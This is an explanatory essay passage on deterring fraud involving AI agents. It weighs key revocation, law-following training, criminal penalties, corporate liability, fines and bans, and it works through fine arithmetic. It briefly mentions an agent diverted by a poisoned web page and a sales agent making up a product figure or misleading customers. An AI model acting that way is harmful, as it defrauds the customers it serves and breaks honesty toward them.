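Revoking an agent's keys, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch, stops it from acting under that identity. This protects the next business it might have defrauded but does little to punish anyone. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated* argues that punishing one agent is close to meaningless when another copy can commit the same crime. A thief can also replace a key for almost nothing, so the threat of revocation mainly deters established businesses.

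Another approach is to train agents not to break the law, which is the subject of *Law-Following AI* (2025). That could make a sales agent less likely to make up a figure for a motor's power, but it would not stop a thief who chose a model without such training.

The thief can at least go to prison, but only if the police find them. Suppose one poisoned page earns a thief £90,000 and the chance of being convicted is one in 50. A fine would have to exceed £4.5 million for the theft to lose money on average, and few thieves could pay that. The National Assessment Centre reports that criminals see fraud as low-risk, so catching more of them would probably deter more fraud than raising the maximum sentence.

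Companies are easier to find. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues that a corporate conviction hurts the people behind the company, because shareholders lose money and officers may lose their careers. Fining the supplier could work the same way if its agent regularly misled customers, but a fine would have little effect on a company with no assets.

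Fines could also give a provider a financial reason to install a security check. A provider that owes each victim only £240 saves money by leaving out a £7,000 check that would stop 18 of 20 thefts a year. If a regulator fined the provider £2,000 for each diverted payment, its yearly cost would be £44,800 without the check and £11,480 with it. Axios describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Either rule would lead this provider to install the check, provided the regulator treated leaving it out as unreasonable.

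A ban would deter a large provider more than a fine would, but it would also affect every honest customer. If 10,000 cafés used the same purchasing agent, banning its provider would leave them all without it, including those that had lost money. A regulator could instead stop the provider from taking new customers, or require its agents to get approval for payments to new accounts, until the provider fixed the problem.
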